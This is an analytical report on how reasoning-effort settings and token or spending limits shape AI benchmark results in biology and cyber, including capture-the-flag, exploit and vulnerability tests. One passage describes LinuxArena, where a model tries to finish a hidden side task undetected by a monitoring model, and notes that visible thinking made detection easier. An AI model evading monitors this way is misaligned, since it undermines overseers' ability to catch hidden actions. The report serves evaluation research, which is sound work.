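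On this view, reasoning should help with a rare fact that the model learned but doesn't readily recall, not with one it never learned. The VCT and World Class Biology are difficult to classify because each tests both knowledge and reasoning. The VCT tests troubleshooting, which should benefit from reasoning, but also the practical know-how that scientists pick up at the bench and rarely write down. World Class Biology tests rare knowledge, but some of its questions also require experimental design or inference between species. To test the hypothesis, evaluators would need to sort the questions by type in advance and report the gain from higher effort for each type.

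## Capture-the-flag and exploit tests at different reasoning settings

Two studies tested each AI model at lower and higher reasoning settings on cyber tasks, and their results differ. In one, high reasoning helped one model, hurt another and made little difference to two more. In the other, GPT-5 solved almost three times as many tasks at high effort as at minimal effort. Two Anthropic system cards published in 2026 report high scores on harder tests, but neither compares reasoning settings on those tests.

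### Disguised capture-the-flag challenges

*Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Gorzynski et al., 2026) tested whether AI agents that can solve a capture-the-flag challenge can still solve it when its code looks different. Its tool, Evolve-CTF, rewrites a challenge's Python code without changing what the code does, so the original solution still works. The tool can rename variables, functions and classes, and it can insert useless loops, conditions, functions or comments, either one kind at a time or all four together. It can also run the resulting code through an obfuscator, which makes code hard to read by encrypting its text and compressing it.

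Renaming and obfuscation can each be on or off, and there are six options for the inserted code (none, one of the four kinds, or all four). That gives 2 × 6 × 2 = 24 versions of each challenge, including the original. The team calls each set of 24 a family and built 16 of them. Two come from Cybench, a benchmark of challenges from security competitions, and the other 14 come from a similar collection called Intercode. Some challenges only require the agent to run a script, while others require it to write code that decrypts a message.

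The study covered nine models. Four of them (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Max) ran at both a lower and a high reasoning setting, which made 13 configurations. Each configuration attempted every version five times, for 1,920 runs. An agent failed a run if it submitted three wrong flags or reached the limit of 200,000 total tokens. The Intercode challenges also had a 50-message limit.

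Honarvar and colleagues added the high settings because earlier research had found that longer reasoning can hurt performance when a task contains distracting information, and the inserted code is designed to distract.

### Scores that rank models against each other

The published score for each configuration measures how often it does better than the others, so it is not a solve rate. For each version of a challenge, Honarvar and colleagues counted how many of each configuration's five runs succeeded and compared that count with those of the other 12. A configuration gets 1 point for having more successful runs than another configuration, half a point for a tie, and nothing for having fewer. Its score is the average over all 12 comparisons and all 384 versions.

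This method ignores the size of a win, so a configuration that solves five runs out of five gets the same point whether the other configuration solved four or none. Scores average 50% across all configurations, and each score depends on which other configurations are in the study. A rise of six percentage points therefore doesn't mean that a model solved 6% more challenges.

| Model | Lower setting (90% interval) | High reasoning (90% interval) | Change in points |
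|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60.4% (58.5 to 62.2) | 56.1% (54.4 to 57.8) | −4.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 46.4% (44.5 to 48.3) | 52.4% (50.7 to 54.0) | +6.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 48.4% (46.8 to 50.1) | 48.8% (47.3 to 50.4) | +0.4 |
| Qwen 3 Max | 48.9% (47.2 to 50.5) | 47.6% (45.9 to 49.3) | −1.3 |

Honarvar and colleagues conclude that reasoning had little impact. This is accurate for the average of the four models but may be wrong for individual ones. The changes for Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Max are well within the margins of error. For Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, the intervals at the two settings don't overlap, and the two models' changes go in opposite directions.

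The intervals may also be too narrow. The 24 versions in a family share one solution, so a model that takes the wrong approach to a challenge may do badly on most of its versions. If the intervals were calculated as if all 384 versions were independent, they understate how much the scores could change with a different set of 16 challenges.

One simple challenge could account for a good part of GPT-5.1's six-point gain. High reasoning helped the model substantially on an Intercode family in which the agent runs a script that produces a decimal number and then gives that number in binary. The family makes up a sixteenth of the score, so going from losing every comparison on it to winning every one would add 6.25 points, though such a complete reversal is unlikely.

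### What the lower setting was

Honarvar and colleagues call the lower setting "default minimal" in their summary of findings and "no reasoning" in their results section. In their appendix, they describe runs in which they did not explicitly set reasoning to high. These may not be the same setting, because many models reason at medium or high effort by default.

This matters most for Gemini 3 Pro. If its default was already high, the study tested one setting twice, and the 4.3-point drop measures only how much scores vary between sets of runs. GPT-5.1's six-point gain would also be much less convincing. Thinking-token counts for each configuration would help settle the question, but the published token averages combine all 13 configurations.

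Models could also reason outside their thinking tokens. The instructions asked every agent to "do some reasoning before your actions" and explain its plan, so a model with thinking switched off would still have reasoned in the text it wrote between commands. In one published run, DeepSeek V3.2 worked through an encryption puzzle in this visible text, realised it had made a wrong assumption about one of the numbers, and changed its approach. A high reasoning setting may add little for a model that already reasons this way, but the study includes DeepSeek V3.2 only at its default setting.

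Claude Opus 4.5 scored 54.6% at the one reasoning setting tested. Honarvar and colleagues left out a high-reasoning run because a thinking budget controlled Claude's reasoning, Anthropic had not defined what budget counts as "high", and further runs would have cost too much. Opus 4.5 did have a "high" effort level, but the team's evaluation software, Inspect, converts it to a thinking budget. The team also tested DeepSeek V3.2 at high but discarded the results because a bug affected its tool use. Grok 4, MiniMax M2.1 and Magistral Medium 3 had no adjustable reasoning setting.

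### Challenges that were too easy or too hard

A test best detects the effect of a setting when models pass it some of the time. If they nearly always pass or nearly always fail, even a real improvement in reasoning will barely change the score. Most of the Evolve-CTF versions had solve rates close to one extreme or the other across all 13 configurations.

| Type of version | Number in each family | Share of runs solved |
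|---|---|---|
| Not obfuscated, with at most one kind of inserted code | 10 | 81.2% to 98.0% |
| Not obfuscated, with all four kinds of inserted code | 2 | 55.7% and 64.0% |
| Obfuscated | 12 | 22.9% to 28.8% |

Even the rates for obfuscated versions overstate the models' ability. In three of the 16 families, the agent only has to run a script, which works however unreadable the code is, and models solved these almost every time. Those three families contribute about 19 points to each rate in the bottom row, so models must have solved only about 8% of the obfuscated versions in the other 13 families.

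That leaves two versions per family in the middle range, where the effect of better reasoning could be easiest to see. Both required more work with tools. With all four kinds of inserted code, the models made 8,776 tool calls, compared with 4,440 on the original challenges, mostly to search through longer files. Searching files may depend less on long reasoning than solving the encryption puzzles does. Reasoning and searching also shared the same token limit, and 97.9% of the failed runs ended by reaching it.

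Honarvar and colleagues wanted challenges that models could already solve, which limits the finding further. To select them, they first tested the Python challenges from both collections on models such as o3 and Claude Sonnet 4. These models reliably solved 19 of the 20 Intercode challenges but only two of the 18 from Cybench, and the team dropped the other 16. The study therefore shows how high reasoning affects performance when an easy challenge is disguised, but not whether it would help with the 16 harder challenges. The latter matters more to safety evaluators, who want to know whether a higher setting gives a model abilities that it appears to lack at a lower one.

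### GPT-5's gain on CyberGym

The other study, *CyberGym* (Wang et al., 2025), introduced a benchmark of 1,507 known vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects. The agent receives a program's source code and a short description of a vulnerability, and it has to produce an input file that crashes the vulnerable version of the program but not the repaired one. Half of the projects have more than 1,100 files, so the agent has to find the relevant code and work out how the program handles its input.

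To save money, the team compared reasoning settings on a random sample of 300 tasks. GPT-5 solved 7.7% of them (about 23) at minimal effort and 22.0% (about 66) at high effort. Chance is very unlikely to produce a difference that large. The sample seems representative of the full benchmark, where GPT-5 solved 7.8% of tasks at minimal effort. Its score at high effort was the highest of any model in the study.

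The team made the same comparison for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-235B-A22B, and reported only "modest gains" from thinking. Some of these gains could be noise. For a model that solves about 15% of tasks, chance could produce a difference of up to five or six percentage points between two runs of 300 tasks.

The Claude models also had a small thinking budget of 2,048 tokens per request, half of what Inspect assigns to *low* effort for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They did extended thinking only after a user message, not after a tool result, so Wang and colleagues turned off the tool-use feature for both Claude models in this comparison. As a result, the agents did not run in their normal way. The small gains for Claude show little about what longer reasoning would have done.

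Wang and colleagues also allowed more output in the thinking runs. They raised the usual cap of 2,048 tokens per call to 4,096 for Qwen3 and the Claude models. Claude's thinking budget equaled the increase, so it had the same room as before for everything else. Qwen3 had no separate thinking budget, so whenever it thought briefly, it could write longer commands than before. The team lists no separate cap for GPT-5. Some of GPT-5's gain could therefore come from having more room to write, though this seems unlikely to explain most of a near tripling.

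GPT-5 may also have taken more steps at high effort. Each run allowed up to 100 iterations of acting and reading the result, and a model that gives up early at minimal effort might use more of them at high effort. Stopping early can lower a score. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model running at medium effort, solved only about 2.5% of the full CyberGym benchmark. CyberGym reports that the model often stopped to ask the user for confirmation, which ended the run, so its low score partly reflects this habit rather than how well it reasons about code.

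In both studies, an OpenAI model showed the clearest gain. OpenAI's models may benefit more from reasoning on cyber tasks, or their lower settings may have reduced reasoning more than other models' lower settings did. GPT-5's settings ranged from minimal to high effort, while Claude's ranged from no thinking to a small budget. Comparing gains per thousand thinking tokens would be fairer, but neither study published the necessary figures.

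CyberGym's scoring adds another uncertainty because any input that crashes the flawed version but not the repaired one passes, even if it triggers a different flaw from the one described. In *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, Ding and Wu (2026) examined a complete run by a newer model, GLM-5.3, which passed 85.3% of the tasks. They judged that 89 of its 1,286 passes triggered the wrong flaw and that another 10 had insufficient evidence. Counting only confirmed passes reduced the score to 78.8%. They also found inconsistent materials in 22.4% of the tasks, though they say their judgements about which flaw each input triggered still need independent checking.

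An agent that tries more inputs at high effort has more chances to crash a program by accident, so some of its extra passes could be accidental. Ding and Wu found that about 8% of passes were wrong. That error rate is too small to explain GPT-5's gain, which would remain even if a third of its passes at high effort were wrong, but it could easily explain a gain of two or three points.

### A perfect score with thinking switched off

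By 2026, leading models were doing far better on CyberGym than GPT-5 had. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports a score of 83% from one attempt at each of the 1,507 tasks. The model also succeeded in all ten attempts at each of the 35 Cybench challenges that Anthropic tested. Anthropic left out the benchmark's other five challenges because of technical constraints.

Anthropic ran both tests at a single setting, which it describes as "no thinking" and default effort. The result doesn't show that reasoning is useless for capture-the-flag tasks.

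One is that the test is saturated, meaning that the model's score has reached the maximum. Switching on extended thinking could not have raised a score of 100% on Cybench, even if it would double the model's success rate on much harder challenges. An evaluator could still learn something from a saturated test by comparing how many tokens or steps the model needs at each setting. Anthropic says it can no longer learn enough from Cybench about the abilities of its leading models.

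The other reason is that the model could still reason. Anthropic gave it a "think" tool for writing down its thoughts between actions. This serves much the same purpose as extended thinking, but an evaluator who counted only the tokens in the model's thinking channel would record zero. The model could also reason in the ordinary text it wrote between commands, as the agents in the Evolve-CTF study did. Anthropic's effort setting governs all of a model's output, so the default effort level may have affected how much the model reasoned both in the tool and in ordinary text.

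"No thinking" in a cyber result therefore means only that extended thinking was turned off. To measure what a model can do without reasoning, an evaluator would also have to remove the think tool and limit the text the model writes between actions. Even then, the model could break a problem down by running many small commands and reading the results. To measure the benefit of extended thinking over other ways of reasoning, the evaluator would keep the think tool available with extended thinking both on and off, and record how often the model uses the tool.

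### Exploit tests in newer system cards

Anthropic has since moved to harder tests. In September 2026 it published a system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards. It dropped CyberGym from the card because models have saturated it, and reported four tests that mostly measure whether a model can turn a flaw into a working exploit. In the section on these tests, Anthropic doesn't state the effort level or whether thinking was on.

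The scores show which tests could detect an effect of reasoning. In the Firefox 147 test, the model tries to write exploits for flaws in an old version of the browser. In the OSS-Fuzz test, the model tries to find new flaws in open-source software without guidance, and it scores higher the more control it gains over the program.

| Result | Mythos 5.1 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147: full exploit | 98.0% of trials | 88.4% of trials | 52.4% of trials |
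| OSS-Fuzz: at least a crash | 78.7% of trials | 80.0% of trials | 79.4% of trials |
| OSS-Fuzz: top score | 17 targets | 13 targets | 4 targets |

A higher reasoning setting could add at most two points to Mythos 5.1's score on the Firefox test, although a lower setting could reduce it. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in about half of its trials, so its score could change substantially in either direction. On OSS-Fuzz, the three models found crashes about equally often but differed in how often they reached the top score. The effect of different settings, if measured only by crashes, might therefore appear to be zero even if reasoning helped a model with the harder work of building an exploit.

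Two of the tests vary something related to reasoning effort. One of them, ExploitBench, uses 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript and awards up to 16 flags for each, depending on how far the model progresses towards a full exploit. In half the runs, the testing software sent the model a message to keep trying whenever it stopped early without a full exploit. Mythos 5.1 averaged 11.80 flags without these messages and 12.61 with them. It achieved a full exploit in 222 of all 410 runs.

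The model had the same 300-turn limit in both conditions, so the gain of 0.81 flags probably came from using turns it would otherwise have left unused. Higher effort might help in the same way, by making a model less likely to stop early. Running each effort level with and without the messages would help separate this persistence from better reasoning. If the advantage of high effort mostly disappeared when every model had to keep going, that would mean low-effort models score lower mainly because they stop early.

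In each of ExploitGym's 869 tasks, a model must turn a known flaw into unauthorised code execution, and Anthropic reports results for time limits of two hours and six hours. The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 was close to Mythos 5 after two hours but had fallen behind by six. A two-hour test would have missed most of the difference between them. It could also make high effort look worse than it is, because a model that reasons longer before each action completes fewer actions within the limit.

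An AI judge checks that each successful ExploitGym run used the intended flaw. In Anthropic's tests, the judge was always the same model as the one evaluated. Anyone comparing effort levels would need to keep the judge's effort fixed, because otherwise a change in the score might come from stricter or looser judging.

Some of the newer tests are close to saturation. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on OpenAI's model, reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench. It scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months and 42.4% on ExploitGym. Only the tests with the lower scores could show whether more reasoning makes this model better at writing exploits.

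### Thinking and safeguards can change what a test measures

Anthropic reports one result for Mythos 5.1 with thinking on and off, in a test called LinuxArena. The test measures stealth as well as hacking skill, because the model has to complete a hidden side task without a monitoring model noticing. Mythos 5.1 succeeded 22% of the time with thinking off and 13.9% of the time with thinking on. The lower score may not mean that thinking made the model less capable. If the monitor could read the model's thinking, turning it on would have made the hidden task easier to detect. Ordinary capture-the-flag tasks have no monitor looking for signs of intent, so thinking would not lower scores in this way.

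Safeguards can also hide the effect of reasoning effort on scores. Anthropic ran the exploit tests on Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards off. On most interfaces, when Fable 5.1's safeguards flag a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. All of the cyber capability tests consistently triggered these safeguards, so Fable 5.1 scores almost the same as Opus 4.8. Someone who tested Fable 5.1 on exploits at low and max effort would mostly be comparing two settings of Opus 4.8, and might wrongly conclude that effort makes little difference to Fable 5.1.

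## How thinking and actions share a task's token limit

Thinking and actions count towards the same token limit, so an agent that reasons for longer before each action may run out of tokens before it finishes the task. Higher effort can therefore improve each step but reduce the number of steps the agent can take.

### Turns lost to longer thinking

Suppose an agent has a total limit of 200,000 tokens, and each turn uses 1,000 tokens for a command and its result. If the agent also thinks for 1,000 tokens per turn, each turn uses 2,000 tokens and the agent gets 100 turns. If it thinks for 9,000 tokens per turn, each turn uses 10,000 and it gets 20 turns. On a task that takes at least 30 turns, the agent that thinks for longer will fail however well it reasons.

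This example counts each token once. By default, Inspect's limits also count the conversation again at every call, when the model re-reads it, though according to UK AISI evaluators can choose to count only output, which includes thinking, or a weighted mix of the two. If each turn produces *c* new tokens and leaves *r* of them in the conversation, the total after *n* turns is:

total = n × c + r × n(n − 1) ÷ 2

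The second term, for re-reading, grows with the square of the number of turns. The table applies the formula to the same limit of 200,000 tokens and leaves out the initial instructions. Models and software differ in whether they keep earlier thinking in the conversation, so the table covers both cases.

| Thinking tokens per turn | Turns if each token counts once | Turns with re-reading, old thinking kept | Turns with re-reading, old thinking dropped |
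|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 13 | 18 |
| 9,000 | 20 | 5 | 12 |

Counting re-read tokens toward the limit leaves both agents with far fewer turns in every case, but it also narrows the gap between them. Longer thinking reduces the number of turns by 80% when each token counts once, but by only a third when the limit counts re-reading and the software drops old thinking. The same increase in effort could therefore leave an agent with too few turns under the first way of counting but enough under the second.

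### Evolve-CTF runs that ran out of tokens

This trade-off may have affected the Evolve-CTF study, in which high reasoning made little difference on average. Of the failed runs, 97.9% ended at the token limit, 1.1% ended with a wrong flag, and 1% ended at the message limit on the Intercode challenges. Honarvar and colleagues chose a limit of 200,000 tokens because it was well above what models needed for the original challenges and kept the cost manageable, but the rewritten challenges took more work.

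The 50-message limit allows about 25 turns, because each turn normally adds one message from the model and one with the result. Failed runs on the Intercode challenges nearly always ran out of tokens before reaching this limit, so they must have used more than 8,000 tokens per turn on average. Much of this was probably re-read input.

With so few turns, one mistake can decide a run. Honarvar and colleagues describe two attempts by DeepSeek V3.2 at the same obfuscated challenge. In both, the model quickly recognised that the code was compressed and wrote a script to decompress it. One script worked, and the model then solved the challenge fairly easily. The other contained a syntax error, and the model tried several approaches that didn't work before it wrote a correct script. By then it had used much of its token allowance, and it ran out before it could finish.

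Honarvar and colleagues conclude that the rewritten code mostly made models work harder and did not lead them to wrong answers. The 97.9% figure is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because an agent that has no idea how to solve a challenge, and doesn't guess, will also run out of tokens. The figure therefore mixes runs that needed slightly more tokens with runs that would have failed at any limit.

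Higher effort may have improved the agents' reasoning but left them fewer turns, so a small net change in scores could be the result of two larger effects that mostly cancelled out. The study doesn't show whether this happened, because it pools the reasons for failure across all 13 configurations and didn't test larger limits, which Honarvar and colleagues say would be interesting but expensive. A direct test would run both reasoning settings at 200,000 tokens and again at a much larger limit, such as 2 million. If high reasoning helped more at the larger limit, the smaller limit had been offsetting part of its benefit.

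### UK AISI's tests with much larger limits

For the main experiment in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at UK AISI ran six models on five benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. They gave each attempt a total limit of 5 to 30 million tokens, with a thinking budget of 16,000 tokens per call, and kept reasoning effort high ("xhigh" for Anthropic's models and "high" for OpenAI's). When a conversation passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced its earlier turns with a summary so that the model could keep working.

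The team ran each attempt only at the full token limit and recorded how many tokens the agent had used when it first reached its final score. From these counts, it worked out what share of attempts would have succeeded under any smaller limit. The resulting curve can't fall as the limit grows.

Raising token limits above those typical of published evaluations improved scores by widely varying amounts. Averaged over the six models, scores rose by 11.9 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and by 11.7 on FrontierMath, though the latter figure is based on only 12 problems. They rose by 1.3 points on Terminal-Bench and 0.3 on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks, where typical limits were already in the millions of tokens. Scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, hardly changed.

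Models also ran out of tokens much less often here than in the Evolve-CTF study. On SWE-Bench Pro, when models were told whether each answer was right, only 0.3% of attempts used up their tokens. Another 31.0% failed because a separate check stopped the model after it kept submitting the same answer. The rules for ending an attempt therefore strongly affect how often agents reach the token limit.

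McFadyen and colleagues took their cyber results from earlier UK AISI tests. In one set, ten models attempted 71 capture-the-flag tasks five times each with up to 50 million tokens. The other is a cyber range called The Last Ones, in which an agent works through 32 steps to steal data from a simulated company's protected database. Five models attempted it five times each with up to 100 million tokens. The appendix describes the tasks, limits and scoring but gives no effort setting or thinking budget, so these tests may not have used the main experiment's high effort setting.

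To judge whether a curve was still rising at the limit, McFadyen and colleagues compared the score at the full limit (the cap) with the score at half of it:

g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) ÷ log₁₀(2)

Here *y* is the score in per cent. Dividing by log₁₀(2), which is about 0.301, converts the gain from one doubling into percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. If a model scored 60% at 25 million tokens and 63% at 50 million, *g* would be about 10. The team describes growth as weak when *g* is below 1.

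All ten models were still improving on the capture-the-flag tasks by this measure. But the threshold is low, because each model made 355 attempts and two successes in the second half of the token allowance are enough to put *g* above 1. The result therefore doesn't show whether doubling the limit again would add half a point or five points.

On The Last Ones, three of the five models were still improving. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, and Claude Mythos Preview, the newest, had levelled off. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that Sonnet 4.5 did so because it reached a point it couldn't get past, and Mythos Preview because it had already completed most of the steps.

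An earlier report, UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), describes tests the institute ran alongside Irregular, an AI security company. Models solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Success increased by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the limit doubled, so *g* would stay about the same across the curve. Each further gain of that size therefore takes twice as many additional tokens as the one before.

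The tests covered only some of each organisation's private tasks, and UK AISI says its samples were large enough to show the effect but too small to estimate success rates precisely. Some of the late successes may be luck, since a model that solves a task after 30 million tokens in one attempt might solve it after 8 million in another. Even so, with the same kind of agent software, newer models gained more from the larger limits than older ones, which suggests the gains depend partly on the model.

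Runs at the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 each on average, and all cost less than $60. To judge whether a larger limit is worth paying for, Irregular proposes using the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. On difficult challenges, the cost per success first fell as the limit rose, then climbed again as more of the money went to attempts that were making no progress.

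As token limits shrink, agents fail first on the longest tasks. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a later summary of this work, compared the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task with the time the task would take a skilled person. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute and millions for one that takes an hour, though individual tasks vary widely around this trend. UK AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours for The Last Ones, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

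The limit can therefore change an estimate of how long a task a model can handle. UK AISI estimated an 80% time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes four times out of five. One recent model's horizon on the capture-the-flag tasks was around 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens and around 4 hours with 50 million. If higher effort makes a model use more tokens per turn, a tight limit should hide the benefits of that effort most on long tasks, where planning ahead may also matter most.

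### Longer work and deeper thought

UK AISI's curves measure what a model gains from working for longer, not from thinking more deeply at each step, because in the main experiment the effort label and the thinking budget per call are the same at every point on a curve. The curves therefore can't replace a comparison of effort settings. Conversations hold at most about 130,000 tokens and each call allows 16,000 thinking tokens, so a single call can't use much more than 150,000 tokens. An attempt that uses 15 million tokens must make about 100 calls or more, and most of its tokens may be re-read input.

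A curve that is still rising at 50 million tokens doesn't mean that a model would do better at max effort than at medium, and longer reasoning might still help a model whose curve is flat. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped making progress on The Last Ones even though it had tokens left, so more calls of the same kind weren't helping. We can't tell from these runs whether longer reasoning at the step where it got stuck would have helped.

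An agent can also use extra tokens to make fresh attempts. McFadyen and colleagues estimated that dividing an agent's total allowance among ten separate attempts, and giving credit if any succeeded, would raise average success on Terminal-Bench from 65.7% to 72.0%. Splitting helped there only when the total was at least about 5 million tokens, since each attempt needs enough tokens to make progress. They did not report this comparison for the cyber tasks.

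To draw effort curves, an evaluator would run the same model at each effort setting with the same large limit and plot one line per setting. The lines could cross. In the simple example that counts each token once, a task that takes 30 turns needs 60,000 tokens when the model thinks for 1,000 tokens per turn and 300,000 when it thinks for 9,000. Between those limits, only the agent that thinks less has a chance of finishing. Above 300,000 tokens, both can finish, and any advantage from better reasoning can appear. If deeper thought let the model finish in fewer turns, the lines would cross at a lower limit. An evaluator who tested only one limit could find that higher effort helps, hurts or makes no difference, depending on where that limit fell relative to the crossing.

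### Attack and defence under a spending cap

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, July 2026) suggests that extra computing power helps with attacking computer systems more than with defending them. The researchers tested agents on 39 Cybench challenges and on 31 questions from Boss of the SOC, a public defensive exercise in which an agent searches a company's logs to work out what attackers did. They limited money instead of tokens, usually to $2.10 per attempt, and the agents didn't know about the limit. On the defensive tasks, the money also had to cover some paid lookups, such as the history of a web address's owners.

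To measure the effect of spending, Kassianik and colleagues rescored the completed attempts, counting any that cost more than $0.80 as failures. The table compares the score under that lower cap with the full score. Brackets give 95% intervals for the change in percentage points.

| Model | Attack: $0.80 to full | Change | Defence: $0.80 to full | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% to 74.4% | +18.8 (10.3 to 29.1) | 91.3% to 93.9% | +2.6 (0.0 to 7.1) |
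| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76.1% to 86.3% | +10.3 (4.3 to 17.1) | 73.0% to 73.0% | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% to 94.0% | +2.6 (0.0 to 6.0) | 74.1% to 81.0% | +6.9 (1.6 to 13.6) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.9% to 43.9% | 0.0 | 73.8% to 77.8% | +4.0 (0.0 to 9.6) |

The split between attack and defence holds for Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, which gained more on attack, but GPT-5.5 gained more on defence. DeepSeek V4 Pro's results don't show whether the split holds, because the team had capped its attack runs at $0.75, so there was no spending above $0.80 to remove.

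Much of the difference between the attack and defence gains of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 comes from how close each model already was to a perfect score. At the lower cap, Opus 4.8 had 44.4 points left to gain on attack but only 8.7 on defence. The gains on the two kinds of task are much more alike when measured as a share of the points available. Opus 4.8 gained 42% of those points on attack and 30% on defence, while GPT-5.5 gained 31% and 27%.

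DeepSeek V4 Flash is the best evidence for a real difference between attack and defence. Its defence score had plenty of room to improve, yet none of its defence attempts that cost more than $0.80 earned any points. Kassianik and colleagues think that extra spending lets an attacking agent explore longer and recover from false starts, while in an investigation it often goes to more searches after the agent has missed the important clue. Tool-call counts fit this explanation. DeepSeek V4 Flash averaged about 145 calls per attack challenge, compared with about 21 for GPT-5.5, and was still solving challenges after more than 800. On defence it made 4,450 calls in total and scored 73.0%, while Opus 4.8 made 603 and scored 93.9%.

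The team also ran DeepSeek V4 Flash on the defensive questions with the cap doubled to $4.20. Its score rose from 73.0% to 73.9%, and the interval for the change runs from 4.9 points lower to 6.9 points higher. This is weak evidence about the value of a larger budget, because the model hardly used the extra money. The runs with the higher cap cost less in total ($39.29 compared with $43.50), or about 42 cents per attempt. A separate limit of 250 messages stopped 14 of the 93 attempts at the higher cap and 8 at the lower one, so it may have limited the model more than the cost cap did.

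Memorization could also flatten the defensive results, because a longer search can't improve on a correct answer the model has memorized. The exercise has been public for years, and when given only the questions, with no tools or logs, Opus 4.8 still scored 50.0% and GPT-5.5 scored 54.9%. Kassianik and colleagues treat their findings on defence as a lesson about how to design evaluations, not as a final claim about how well agents would do such work in practice.

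These budget comparisons all keep reasoning effort fixed. The study varies effort in one comparison, which covers only the defensive questions. GPT-5.5 scored 81.0% at its default setting and 81.4% at high effort, which cost 14% more and used 7% more tool calls. Separate runs on this test can differ by far more than 0.4 points. When the team retested the three GPT-5.6 models ten days later, at the same effort and with the same cap, all three scored 12 to 15 points lower on defence. The team had gained a higher access status with OpenAI in the meantime, and it can't say whether that, a change on OpenAI's side or something else caused the drop.

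## Why scores level off or fall with longer reasoning

When a score doesn't rise at a higher reasoning setting, the test may be saturated, or the setting may not have changed how much the model reasoned. If the model did reason for longer and still had room to improve, the other common explanations are that it lacked a fact or a way to check its work, abandoned a right answer, got distracted by irrelevant material, kept checking its work instead of finishing, or hit a cap before it answered.

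Biology and cyber tests provide some evidence that models lack needed knowledge, check their work repeatedly, and run out of tokens or time. The evidence that models abandon right answers comes from a medical benchmark, and the evidence that they get distracted comes mostly from puzzles and other general tests.

### Missing knowledge or feedback

The two small models that Li and colleagues tested on LAB-Bench gained more from relevant facts than from training to reason at length, so missing knowledge seems to have held them back.

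Among larger models, McFadyen and colleagues found the clearest plateau on HealthBench, using 100 of its harder conversations about health. Physicians wrote the scoring criteria, and another model judges whether a reply meets each one. Scores for all six models levelled off within 16,000 tokens, a typical allowance in published tests. Raising the limit from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added an average of 0.3 points (± 0.4).

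Almost no attempt used the larger limit. The software ended an attempt once the model had given at least three answers in a row that a judge model considered equivalent. Nearly every HealthBench attempt ended this way, and at most 0.5% ran out of tokens. The plateau therefore shows that models soon stopped producing new answers, even though the software kept prompting them to try a different approach, but not what millions of tokens of further reasoning would have added. The judge may also have stopped some attempts too early, because one extra sentence can earn points without changing the reply much overall.

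McFadyen and colleagues suggest three possible causes: missing knowledge, a grader that can't recognise better answers, and agent software that doesn't suit the task. Missing knowledge is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a model that lacked the facts would gain little from starting again. When the team split the token allowance among ten fresh attempts, as it also did on Terminal-Bench, average success on HealthBench rose from 50.1% to 78.4%. Some of that rise is luck, since ten tries give a borderline reply more chances to pass.

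A model may also stop improving because it can't verify its answer. McFadyen and colleagues ran each task with and without feedback on the model's submissions. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting answers raised success by 25.2 percentage points with feedback on whether each answer was correct, and by 9.3 points without it. Part of the difference may come from ruling out wrong answers one at a time, which doesn't require better reasoning. On HealthBench, models gained 15.7 points from resubmitting with feedback on their scores and 12.7 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Lack of feedback is therefore unlikely to explain the plateau on HealthBench.

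In many cyber tasks, the model can find out whether an attempt worked, for example by submitting a flag or checking whether an input crashes the program. This feedback may be one reason all ten models were still improving on UK AISI's capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million tokens. On a virology question set, by contrast, the model answers once and never learns whether it was right.

An evaluator can test for missing knowledge by adding the relevant facts to the prompt. If the score stayed flat as thinking tokens increased but rises with the added facts, the model probably lacked those facts or couldn't recall them. If telling the model whether its answer is right raises the score instead, the problem was a lack of feedback.

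### Leaving a right answer

Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to replace a good answer with a worse one. McFadyen and colleagues looked for this in the attempts without feedback by scoring the first or last submission instead of the best. This lowered success rates on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench, where models reached a correct answer and then switched to a worse one. It made no difference on SWE-Bench Pro, where models kept their correct solutions.

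The team's main curves can't show this kind of regression because they plot each attempt's best score so far. In the invented example below, a model submits three replies to the same HealthBench conversation.

| Tokens used | Score of the new reply | Credit if the best reply counts | Credit if the last reply counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| 10,000 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 20,000 | 40% | 60% | 40% |

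Under the best-reply rule, an attempt gets no credit until its best reply arrives and keeps that credit afterwards, so the curve stays at 60%. Scoring the last reply instead shows the fall to 40%.

Scoring a model on its best submission makes more sense for tasks such as writing an exploit, where the user can recognise success, than for virology questions, where the user often can't. McFadyen and colleagues say that scoring the first or last submission is arguably closer to real use. In a small pilot, however, a language model used to pick the best submission recovered much of the score lost by not counting the best one on some benchmarks.

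The setup may have encouraged models to abandon right answers. After every submission, the software prompted the model either to refine its answer or to try a substantially different approach. Raising the effort setting doesn't add such a prompt, so models may abandon right answers less often in ordinary use.

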